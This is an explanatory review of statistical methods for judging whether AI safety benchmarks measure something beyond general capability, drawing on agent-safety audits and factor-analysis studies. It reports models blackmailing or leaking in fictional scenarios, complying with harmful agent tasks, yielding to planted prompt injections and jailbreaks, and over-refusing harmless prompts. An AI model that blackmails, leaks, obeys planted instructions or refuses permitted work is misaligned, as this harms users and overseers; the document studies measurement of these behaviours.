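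That result is weaker than it looks, because InjecAgent barely separated the models. Attacks never succeeded against ten of the 11 models with complete results, and succeeded 2% of the time against the other. The reversals between the other benchmarks are more convincing. Grok 4.20 completed far more of the harmful AgentHarm tasks than any other model, but was the hardest to attack on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 was among the safest on AgentHarm, but every AgentDojo attack against it succeeded.

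AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test resistance to planted instructions, so their scores should agree if both measure it well. Wang and colleagues planned to check this, but only five of their models have AgentDojo scores, too few for a useful estimate.

### No common safety factor

The PCA mentioned earlier used 18 models' scores for R-Judge specificity, InjecAgent resistance, AgentHarm safety, MMLU and GPQA. No component passed parallel analysis. In the rank-based version, the first component explained 40.8% of the total variance, which is 5 for five standardised variables. Its variance was therefore 2.04, below the threshold of 2.18 from random data.

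The result was close and depends on the type of correlation. With ordinary correlations, the first component explains 48.7% of the variance, or about 2.43, which would exceed the same threshold. Wang and colleagues still decline to infer a safety factor, for good reasons. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. AgentHarm pointed in the opposite direction from the other four variables, and its direction reversed when they left out Meta's three models. Since two of the five variables are MMLU and GPQA, even a component that clearly exceeded the threshold could have reflected capability more than safety.

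### Capability and avoiding blackmail

The audit also compares the models on three outside tests. One puts them in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, and a model's score is the share of 100 decisions in which it does neither. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

Among the first 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaking, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. Wang and colleagues then added models in two stages. The correlation was +0.54 among the six models from the first stage and +0.01 among the 13 from the second. Across all 40 models it was −0.16.

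Neither the old correlation (−0.44, interval −0.85 to +0.09) nor the new one (−0.16, interval −0.54 to +0.22) is distinguishable from zero. The change between them could also be chance, since its interval runs from −0.25 to +0.78. Before the second stage, the researchers predicted that the new correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation fell within that range, but its interval included −0.44. This was not an independent test, because the 40 models include the 21 that prompted the prediction.

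The newer models might come from a different mix of developers, so Wang and colleagues drew groups of 21 models from the larger panel, with the same number from each developer as in the original. The median correlation across these groups was −0.17, so the mix of developers alone doesn't explain the original −0.44. Newer models may behave differently, but the data can't establish that.

Comparing two outcomes on the same 20 models gives a firmer result. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary agent tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaking. The difference between these correlations is about 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, and it barely changed when Wang and colleagues left out any one developer's models. So in this panel, more capable models did not tend to score higher on both outcomes. But Wang and colleagues didn't run the ordinary tasks on the newer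 models, so they couldn't check whether the difference holds in the larger panel.

### What remains after adjustment

The ordinary agent tasks come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), where an agent has to solve a simulated user's problem by conversing and using tools. Wang and colleagues used 40 retail tasks. The third outside test measures resistance to jailbreaks, with 50 harmful requests presented in three ways.

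The table shows the partial rank correlation of each safety score with each outside test, adjusted for the composite of MMLU and GPQA. The panels have 19 to 21 models.

| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaking | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent resistance | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
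| AgentHarm safety | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

None of the safety scores has a detectable link with task success beyond what the composite predicts, but the audit could easily have missed a real one. With 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. The interval for AgentHarm and task success runs from −0.79 to +0.23, so models that score as safer on AgentHarm could be much worse at ordinary tasks, or slightly better.

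Among the correlations with avoiding blackmail and leaking, the +0.37 for R-Judge specificity is the largest, but it depends on the metric. On the 18 models that took all three of the widely run benchmarks, the correlation is +0.41 for specificity, +0.19 for balanced accuracy and −0.46 for recall. None of the three is statistically significant. Flagging danger more readily tends to raise recall and lower specificity, which may explain why the sign flips. If so, the correlation reflects how readily a model flags danger more than how well it recognises it. When Wang and colleagues added five models to the panel of 20, the correlation for specificity dropped to +0.23, below the minimum of 0.30 they had set for continuing, so they stopped testing models on R-Judge.

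InjecAgent's correlations also depend on how the score treats invalid outputs. Its correlation with task success is +0.16 when the score ignores them, +0.09 when they count as safe and +0.30 when they count as successful attacks. Because weak models produce more invalid outputs, counting them as successful attacks makes the safety score partly a measure of capability, and controlling for the composite may not fully remove that effect.

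### Two tests of harmful compliance

AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance correlate at +0.72 across 19 models (p = 0.0005), the only clear link in the table. Capability as measured here can't explain it, because the capability composite correlates at only +0.08 with jailbreak resistance in this panel. It could therefore produce a correlation of at most 0.08 between jailbreak resistance and any other score.

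But the two tests measure much the same thing. For the jailbreak test, Wang and colleagues used the StrongREJECT scorer, in which a language model rates each response. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* gives the formula in its description of the scorer (2025):

$$\text{harm score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

Refusal is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. Specificity means how detailed the harmful information is. The scorer converts the specificity and convincingness ratings from a five-point scale to a range of 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a compliant answer scores the average of the two converted ratings, so one rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. AgentHarm likewise gives no harm points for a refusal and more points the further the model gets with a harmful task. If both measures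 work, they should correlate, and psychologists call such a correlation convergent evidence. It supports AgentHarm as a measure of harmful compliance, but not of safety in general, since AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaking is only +0.13.

The two tests might still agree only because weak models fail at harmful tasks and give vague answers to harmful questions, which would make them look safe on both. To check this, Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with the share of tasks each model refused, as judged by a different language model. The partial correlation was still +0.67, so failed attempts can't explain most of the agreement.

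Models that refuse everything would also do well on both tests, so Wang and colleagues tested the models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They found no correlation between AgentHarm safety and refusals of these prompts (−0.01 across 17 models). This is weaker evidence because most of the models refused 15% or less of the prompts, with the exceptions of Claude 3 Haiku (60%) and o3-mini (30%).

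The p-value treats each model as independent, but models from one developer often have similar safety training, so Wang and colleagues also resampled developers. For every possible combination of eight developers, with repeats allowed, they recalculated the partial correlation using all the models from each developer drawn. The 95% interval runs from +0.17 to +0.97, so the link is probably positive but could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

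Even that is less certain because two models, Command R and Qwen2.5 7B, had no usable AgentHarm result. Wang and colleagues tried every combination of scores the two could have received, in steps of 0.01, and the partial correlation stayed positive, between +0.46 and +0.78. But if both models had received a safety score of 0.90, the interval from resampling developers would run from −0.22 to +0.90. That score is plausible because a model that struggles to use tools will complete few harmful tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B got 0.89. The +0.72 therefore applies only to models that could complete the test.

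### Differences within and between developers

The larger panel has at least four models from each of six developers. Comparing models from one developer removes many differences in training and safety policy but leaves very few models in each comparison. The table shows how capability correlates with the two safety outcomes among each developer's models.

| Developer | Models | Jailbreak resistance | Avoiding blackmail and leaking |
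|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| Qwen | 5 | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Google | 4 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Weighted average | | +0.26 | −0.14 |

The averages are near zero partly because positive and negative correlations cancel out. The individual figures are also very noisy. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect reversal like Mistral's would happen by chance one time in 24. The pattern is compatible with capability having different effects at different developers, but also with no consistent effect anywhere.

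Across all 41 models, the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance is +0.34, up from +0.08 among the first 21. The interval for the change again includes zero. Some of the increase could come from newer models having both higher benchmark scores and better safety training.

Models with similar benchmark scores can behave very differently. At about the same composite score, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek V3 in 19%. Wang and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for the composite, differences between developers account for about 34% of the remaining variation in how often models avoid blackmail and leaking, and 57% of the remaining variation in jailbreak resistance. These estimates cover seven developers with at least three models each.

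Safety training is the obvious explanation, but some of the difference could be capability that the composite misses, because MMLU and GPQA don't test planning or tool use. A tool-use benchmark would be a useful second control. Wang and colleagues piloted one, but it rewarded strict syntax in the commands that models send to tools.

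## Factor models that try to separate behaviour from capability

Adding a tool-use benchmark to the composite would cover one missing ability, but researchers can't always guess which abilities matter. They can use a factor model with several dimensions to estimate those abilities from the scores instead. They can also use it to test whether general capability accounts for a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, or whether the behaviour requires a separate dimension.

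### Scores and single answers

With two factors, a model's score on test j is

$$x_j = \lambda_{j1}F_1 + \lambda_{j2}F_2 + e_j$$

Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the model's levels on two unobserved dimensions, with a loading λ for each and an error term $e_j$ as before. If the factors are uncorrelated, tests $j$ and $k$ correlate at $\lambda_{j1}\lambda_{k1} + \lambda_{j2}\lambda_{k2}$. In the earlier example of skill at long computer tasks, a perfect adjustment for general capability lowered the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.38. A two-factor model accounts for all of the 0.60 if the table contains enough other tests of computer skill to identify the second factor.

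Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, models the answers to individual questions instead of total scores. In its multidimensional form, the probability that a model gives the answer that earns credit is

$$P = \sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The model's abilities are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Each question has its own $a_1$ and $a_2$, which set how strongly the answer depends on each ability, and its own $d$, which is higher for easier questions. The function σ turns any number into a probability.

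Suppose one model is good at reasoning but unsafe (θ values of 1 and −1) and another is the reverse. A question about social bias takes careful reading, so its a values are 2 for reasoning and 0.2 for safety, with d = 0. The good reasoner answers well 86% of the time and the other model 14%. For a plainly harmful request, the a values are swapped, so the percentages are too. A safety benchmark that averaged the two questions would give both models 50%.

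Factor models have many quantities to estimate. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) notes that exams for people often have far more test takers than questions, and that language models' abilities may be skewed or clustered instead of normally distributed. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable the estimates can be by splitting their language models into two halves. They found the 25 questions in AdvBench, a test of harmful requests, that best separated the models in one half. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated power to separate models. Adding prior assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

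### Reasoning and safety in BenchMIRT

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies multidimensional item response theory to capability and safety together. The study used the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. Ai2 ran the analysis without specifying what each benchmark measured. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety.

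The table shows how some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension. In Ai2's own figures, tests such as HarmBench correlate negatively with the safety dimension, so a higher score on it apparently means a less safe model. The direction of an estimated dimension is arbitrary, and the table reverses the signs for safety so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Reasoning | Safety |
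|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answers more knowledge questions correctly | +0.97 | +0.21 |
| MATH | Solves more competition maths problems | +0.70 | +0.41 |
| HarmBench | Complies with fewer harmful requests | +0.32 | +0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Resists jailbreaks and answers harmless prompts | +0.14 | +0.90 |
| StrongReject | Complies with fewer harmful requests | −0.16 | +0.84 |
| XSTest | Refuses harmful prompts but not harmless ones | +0.46 | +0.53 |
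| BBQ | Relies less on social stereotypes | +0.85 | +0.06 |
| WMDP | Shows less dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ scores follow reasoning almost entirely. WMDP scores do too, but in the opposite direction. *Safetywashing* reports a similar result for WMDP, using different models and a composite score. Explaining scores on tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks clearly requires a second dimension.

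Ai2's announcement doesn't report the correlation between the reasoning and safety dimensions, but it can be bounded using the other figures there. Reasoning correlates at +0.97 with MMLU-Pro and safety at only +0.21, so the two dimensions can't be very similar. Together with the figures for StrongReject, this puts their correlation between about −0.05 and +0.4.

If the reasoning and safety dimensions were uncorrelated, HarmBench and WildJailbreak would correlate at 0.32 × 0.14 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.85. Adjusting for reasoning alone would give a partial correlation of 0.86, which a researcher might mistake for a link specific to these two benchmarks. Adjusting for safety as well would reduce it to zero, because it comes from a tendency that both benchmarks share with the other tests of harmful requests.

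Analysing single questions also shows where a benchmark measures more than one thing. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which check for needless refusals, depend more on reasoning than its harmful ones do. HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, are much less related to safety than its other questions.

Ai2 had BenchMIRT predict answers it had not seen, and 79% of the predictions were right. A simpler method, which assumes that a language model does about as well on each question as on the whole benchmark, got 70%. But the simpler method ignores how hard each question is, so a factor model with only one dimension might also have beaten it. Repeating the analysis from scratch gave the same two dimensions, which shows that the estimation is stable, but Ai2 says that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. The language models it analysed all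 date from March 2025 or earlier.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did use a different mix, and found three dimensions within safety alone. They estimated the abilities of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and factor-analysed the estimates. A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while a three-factor model explained 77% and fitted well. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

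The strictness factor looks like the single tendency towards caution that could also explain the refusal results of Desai and colleagues. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, load on it in opposite directions. The analysis can't show whether the truthfulness factor partly reflects capability, because none of the eight benchmarks is an ordinary capability test.

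*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that one dimension was too few to describe answers to HarmBench. But increasing the number from two to five barely improved predictions of hidden answers, lowering the average log-loss from 0.287 to 0.282. According to the study, this kind of analysis can't establish what the extra dimensions represent.

### Putting model size into the factor model

Ryan Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that the dominant factor in earlier studies was mostly a proxy for model size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, taken from Hugging Face's public Open LLM Leaderboard. Adjusting for parameter count lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained.

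Kearns's structured capabilities model divides this remainder further. It can be written as

$$f_k = w_k \log n + u_k, \qquad x'_j = \sum_k \lambda_{jk} f_k + e_j$$

where n is the number of parameters, $f_k$ is the model's level on ability k, $w_k$ is the effect of size on that ability, and $u_k$ is the part of the ability that size doesn't predict. The score $x'_j$ is the task score after a transformation that allows for guessing and straightens the S-shaped relationship between ability and accuracy. A partial correlation that adjusts for size leaves $u_k$ and $e_j$ mixed together. This model separates them, so a researcher can distinguish an ability that several tasks share from the quirks of one task.

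In an ordinary factor model of the untransformed scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In the structured model, which transforms the scores and includes size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A model with the transformation but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation must have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns instead concludes that his model removes a dominant factor that represented size.

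The structured model also does not make the abilities independent of size. Size still predicts 38% to 55% of the variance in its three largest factors, which the equation allows because it treats size as a cause of ability. Comparing language models with size held constant would require using $u_k$ instead of $f_k$.

Kearns tested the model by leaving out each task in turn and predicting the top fifth of its scores from the rest. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for abilities from PCA and 3.561 for size alone. The advantage over PCA was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one task.

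### A general factor and a factor for each benchmark

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, using individual questions from its six benchmarks. They applied confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher decides beforehand which questions may load on which factors and then checks how well that structure fits the data. They compared six such structures on repeated samples of questions.

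| Structure | Error of fit (RMSEA) | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated factors, one for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor that acts through the benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

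AUC is the same measure as AUROC, applied here to telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The most flexible structure had the smallest fitting error but predicted held-out answers poorly, a sign that it had fitted noise in the data. Fit alone is therefore a poor guide to how many dimensions to use. Hardy and colleagues also assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted each structure to see how much of its advantage depended on the real grouping.

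They settled on a model with a general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors, the same type that Ilić and Gignac used. The model separates the general factor from what is specific to each benchmark, so that factor is a cleaner control than a single benchmark such as MMLU-Pro.

It also makes the relationship with size more consistent. Hardy and colleagues calculated the reliability of the slope that relates performance to the logarithm of size:

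$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \text{variance of the slope between groups}}$$

where β is the average slope and the groups are benchmarks, architectures, contributors and types of post-training. For raw scores the reliability was 0.53, which means that the slopes vary nearly as much as the average slope itself. A study that adjusts raw scores for size with one slope will therefore remove too much in some groups and too little in others. For the general factor, the reliability was 0.97.

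Even so, none of the six structures fully explained the answers. Some pairs of questions remained correlated after the model had accounted for every factor.

### Rotation

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) derived eight factors from the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, rather than specifying them in advance. The factors include long-document comprehension, graduate-level reasoning, "entailment and bias" and "social and ethical judgment". A model with several factors can control for shared skills that a single composite score would miss. For example, the summarisation task XSum and the reading task SQuAD have loadings of 0.86 and 0.85 on long-document comprehension, so that factor alone would produce a correlation of 0.73 between them.

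The behavioural factors are less convincing. BBQ loads on the same factor as two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, which fits Ai2's finding that BBQ mostly measures reasoning. The strongest loading on the social and ethical judgment factor is 0.38, for a test about offensive comments, so the factor explains only about 14% of the variance in even that task. Language models generated the factor names from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings.

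Maimon and colleagues settled on eight factors partly by using a rule that keeps any factor that accounts for more variance than a single standardised test. This rule would keep more than a dozen factors in random data for 60 models and 44 tasks, so it can't show that all eight are real. The factors were stable when the researchers left out 30% of the models and changed little when they left out one task, but changed much more when they extracted six or seven factors instead.

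The comparison with human preferences was also mixed. Among 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with Chatbot Arena ratings, compared with 0.28 for PCA. A plain average of the task scores did better than both, at about 0.86.

Another difficulty with models like this is rotation. The loadings depend on where the researcher places the axes, and many placements reproduce the observed correlations equally well. Suppose a factor analysis of many tests gives a benchmark and a behaviour the loadings in the first row below. The loadings in the other two rows fit the correlations exactly as well.

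| Solution | Benchmark's loadings on factors 1 and 2 | Behaviour's loadings on factors 1 and 2 | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.57 and 0.57 | 0 and 0.71 | 0 |
| C | 0.80 and 0 | 0 and 0.71 | 0.71 |

In all three solutions, the benchmark and the behaviour correlate at 0.40. If factor 1 is called "capability", the behaviour depends partly on capability in solution A and not at all in solution B. In solution C, the behaviour has its own factor, which is closely related to capability. Controlling for factor 1 leaves a correlation of 0 between the benchmark and the behaviour in A and C, but 0.49 in B. Controlling for both factors leaves 0 in all three, so the choice of rotation matters only when a researcher treats one factor as capability.

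Researchers usually choose the solution that is easiest to interpret. Maimon and colleagues used Varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and, as far as possible, makes each loading either large or close to zero. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a method that lets factors correlate, and they reported a correlation of 0.65 between strictness and contextual harm. Neither method can establish that its factors correspond to separate causes inside the models.

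A confirmatory model avoids this freedom by fixing some loadings at zero, but the result depends on whether the analyst chose the right ones. An analyst who had allowed BBQ to load only on safety, for example, would have counted some reasoning ability as safety.

### Distinct abilities that work almost equally well as controls

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, prefer confirmatory models because the data can reject a structure that the researcher fixed in advance. They fitted one to the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to 14,042 MMLU questions. Each question could load on only one of two abilities, science and technology (STEM) or non-STEM, based on the MMLU designers' labels. These labels only roughly match the skill a question needs, since college biology counts as STEM but needs a lot of recall, and formal logic counts as non-STEM.

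The two abilities are statistically distinct, although they correlated at 0.965. The audit found practically no chance that the true correlation was above 0.99, and the model with two abilities predicted hidden answers better than a model with one. A simpler comparison of scores on equally long sets of STEM and non-STEM questions, corrected for measurement error, gave a correlation of 0.977.

In practice the difference is tiny. The two-ability model improved the prediction of hidden answers by a total of 243.6 nats, a unit of log-probability, across about 700,000 answers. On average, it raised the probability given to the actual answer by a factor of about 1.0003.

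Controlling for either ability would also have nearly the same effect. In the first example, capability alone produced a correlation of 0.56 between a behaviour and a benchmark. If non-STEM ability took the place of capability there, controlling for STEM ability, the wrong one, would still reduce the correlation to 0.08. A significant test for a second dimension therefore doesn't mean that a study needs to adjust for it. That depends on how strongly the dimensions correlate in the panel and how much each one affects the behaviour.

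That correlation can be lower in panels whose models vary less in ability. The models in the audit range from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters. If the spread of their common ability were half as large and the differences between STEM and non-STEM ability stayed the same, the correlation would drop to about 0.87. The two standardised abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 83.5% of the models, but Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its non-STEM ability. The choice of control could matter more in a panel with many models tuned for reasoning.

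### Leaderboards full of near-copies

Many of the thousands of models on a leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of the same few base models, so they aren't independent observations. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 models included only 869 distinct sets of weights and 50 combinations of base family and size. A 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.965 would run from 0.960 to 0.969 with 1,000 independent models, but from about 0.94 to 0.98 with 50.

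Near-copies can also distort the factors. If hundreds of entries come from one base model that is unusually weak at two tasks, those tasks will correlate more strongly across the leaderboard, and the weakness may appear in a factor analysis as a separate ability. Kearns removed models with missing scores but, unlike Ilić and Gignac, did not remove near-copies.

Hardy and colleagues kept the related entries and estimated that about 9% of the variation in scores came from differences between contributors, the people and organisations that submitted the models. This was more than came from architecture or type of post-training. The share reflects differences in training and documentation as well as copying. Near-copies also weaken tests that hold out answers at random, because they remain in the data and help to predict a model's hidden answers. A stricter test would hold out every model from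 one base family and check whether the same factors still predict those models' answers.

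## What a few dozen models can and cannot show

Leaderboard analyses can use thousands of models, but most of the behavioural studies described so far had between 10 and 40. Samples this small limit what we can learn from a partial correlation, and some problems would remain even with many more models.

### How precise a partial correlation is

Fisher's approximation gives an interval for a correlation r. It converts r to a value z whose sampling error depends only on the number of models n and the number of control variables k:

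$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-k-3}}$$

A partial correlation of 0.40 from 25 models with one control has a Fisher z of 0.424. The standard error of z is 1/√21 = 0.218, which gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about 0.00 to 0.69. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no link to one that accounts for nearly half of the remaining variance.

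The table gives intervals for other values and the number of models a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of each size. These figures assume one control variable and independent models.

| Partial correlation | 95% interval with 25 models | Models needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.22 to 0.56 | 195 |
| 0.30 | −0.12 to 0.63 | 86 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.69 | 48 |
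| 0.50 | 0.12 to 0.75 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.81 | 20 |

With 25 models, a correlation must exceed 0.40 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.30, a study has about a 29% chance of finding a significant one, and when it does, its estimate will be at least a third too high. This is one reason an early result, such as the trade-off between two agent-safety scores found in seven models, can disappear when more models are added.

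In a small panel of models, a real link can also look like a product of general capability. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* concludes that general capability explains the correlations between its main score and two benchmarks, Balrog (games) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks). After adjustment for the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation is 0.07 for Balrog, across 13 models, and 0.30 for WeirdML, across 43. By Fisher's approximation, the 95% confidence intervals run from −0.52 to 0.62 for Balrog and from about 0.00 to 0.55 for WeirdML, so either link could still be substantial.

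The number of models needed depends on the claim. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) used 15, which gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation near zero. That is precise enough for its stated purpose, distinguishing strong agreement between measures from little or none. *One Capability or Many?* needed a whole table of correlations for its factor models, so it kept only benchmarks that shared more than 100 models with every other benchmark, which keeps the standard error below about 0.1.

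### Error in the capability proxy

More models don't help if the control is a poor measure of capability. In the first example, capability alone produced a correlation of 0.56 between a behaviour and a benchmark. Suppose a researcher adjusts for a proxy that correlates at q with capability, and the proxy's error is unrelated to the other two scores. The partial correlation is then

$$\frac{0.56\,(1-q^2)}{\sqrt{(1-0.49\,q^2)(1-0.64\,q^2)}}$$

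The partial correlation should be zero, but it is 0.20 if q is 0.9 and 0.32 if q is 0.8. Parameter count had a q of 0.54 in Ilić and Gignac's data, and using it as the proxy gives a partial correlation of 0.48.

A larger panel makes the false result more convincing. The spurious correlation of 0.32 would be statistically significant about a third of the time with 25 models and about 90% of the time with 100.

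*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem using ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the link (−0.02). Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a statistically significant correlation of 0.33. Across 10,000 repeats of the simulation, adjusting for the ratings left a spurious link 92% of the time.

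They also calculated how often such an analysis would find a link that isn't there when both the predictor and the control contain error. With 30 observations and correlations of 0.6 with the confounder, the rate rises from the intended 5% to 7% at a reliability of 0.8 and to 12% at 0.4. With 3,000 observations and correlations of only 0.3, it rises to 16% and 48% at the same reliabilities. *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) warns that tests with an error-prone control often exceed their stated false-positive rate, and proposes tests that remain valid if the error is random.

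Adjusting for a poor proxy is usually better than not adjusting at all. Peña (2020), in *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, proves that for binary variables, under a condition researchers can check, the adjusted estimate lies between the unadjusted one and the truth. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) also supports the usual practice of adjusting in several realistic settings. But these results require the proxy's error to be unrelated to the two scores under study. That requirement fails if, for example, the proxy and the behavioural measure are both multiple-choice tests and some models are simply better at that format.

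Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which combine a factor model with a regression and so allow for measurement error. Researchers can also use them to find how good the proxy would have to be for a conclusion to hold. With one proxy, a simple calculation gives the answer. Capability explains the whole link if the proxy's squared correlation with capability equals

$$\frac{r_{XP}\,r_{BP}}{r_{XB}}$$

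where P is the proxy. Suppose the behaviour and the benchmark correlate at 0.60 with each other, and at 0.60 and 0.70 with the proxy. The partial correlation is 0.32, and the formula gives 0.42/0.60 = 0.70, which means a proxy that correlates at 0.84 with capability. If the actual figure were 0.80, the true partial correlation would be −0.18, so the apparent link would have the wrong sign. If the proxy were as good as the average of ten benchmarks with loadings of 0.8, it would correlate at 0.97 with capability, and the corrected value would be 0.29.

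Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, prove that a researcher with two independent proxies can identify an effect without knowing how much error each contains, provided the proxies carry enough information about the confounder. With one proxy, the researcher may only be able to test whether there is any effect.

In the example with no link, suppose the two proxies correlate with capability at 0.9 and 0.8. The researcher doesn't know these two figures, but sees that the behaviour correlates at 0.63 with the first proxy, the benchmark at 0.64 with the second, and the proxies at 0.72 with each other. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.63 × 0.64/0.72 = 0.56 between the behaviour and the benchmark, which matches the raw correlation. The calculation works only if the two proxies' errors are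 unrelated, so two similar exams from the same leaderboard would be a poor choice.

### When the control contains the benchmark

A composite proxy for general capability may include the benchmark under study. If the proxy and the benchmark correlate at 0.95, adjusting for the proxy leaves 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the benchmark's variance. If measurement error makes up 5% of the original variance, it makes up about half of what is left. A true partial correlation of 0.40 would then appear as about 0.28, and detecting it would take about 100 models instead of 48.

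In the data from *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, WeirdML has a correlation of 0.95 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index leaves less than a tenth of the variation in WeirdML ranks unexplained. The partial correlation of 0.30 applies only to that remainder.

The usual remedy is a leave-one-out composite, calculated for each benchmark from all the others. This matters most when the composite contains few benchmarks. If three benchmarks each have a loading of 0.8, any one of them correlates at 0.87 with the average of all three but at 0.71 with the average of the other two. With ten benchmarks, the figures are 0.82 and 0.78. Near-duplicates of the benchmark should also be left out, since a composite that contains MMLU overlaps heavily with MMLU-Pro.

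Leaving benchmarks out also makes the control noisier. In the example with no link, controlling for the average of two remaining benchmarks leaves a spurious partial correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.07 for the average of nine. Researchers using this method therefore need a broad set of benchmarks from the start.

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* covers 45 models, which leaves a margin of about 0.3 in either direction on each partial correlation between two tasks, so any single pair is weak evidence. The gap between closely related pairs and the rest is firmer evidence. When the researchers shuffled the labels 20,000 times, under 1% of the shuffles gave a gap as large as the real one.

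### Models from the same family

The intraclass correlation measures how similar the models in a family are, as the share of the variation in a score that lies between families. For an average score, the standard correction, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to groups of similar prompts, divides the number of observations by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where m is the size of each group and ρ here is the intraclass correlation. For a correlation between two scores, a rough version replaces ρ with the product of the two scores' intraclass correlations. If families resemble each other on one score but not on the other, the product is close to zero and little information is lost.

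If 40 models come from eight families of five, and both scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is 40 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.6² = 2.44. The panel therefore carries roughly as much information as 16 independent models. For a partial correlation of 0.40, the 95% confidence interval is −0.14 to 0.76, compared with 0.10 to 0.64 if all 40 models were independent.

After adjusting for capability, the effective sample size depends on how similar models in the same family are in the part of each score that capability doesn't predict. With the shares that the audit of agent-safety benchmarks attributed to developers (34% and 57%), 40 models in families of five would provide about as much information as 23 independent models.

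Testing each model on more prompts doesn't make up for a shortage of model families. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) collected 8,830 responses to measure sycophancy, but they came from eight variants of one family, Gemini. Because the same 350 prompts recur, the responses provide only about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. More responses would measure these eight variants more precisely, but wouldn't show how other families behave.

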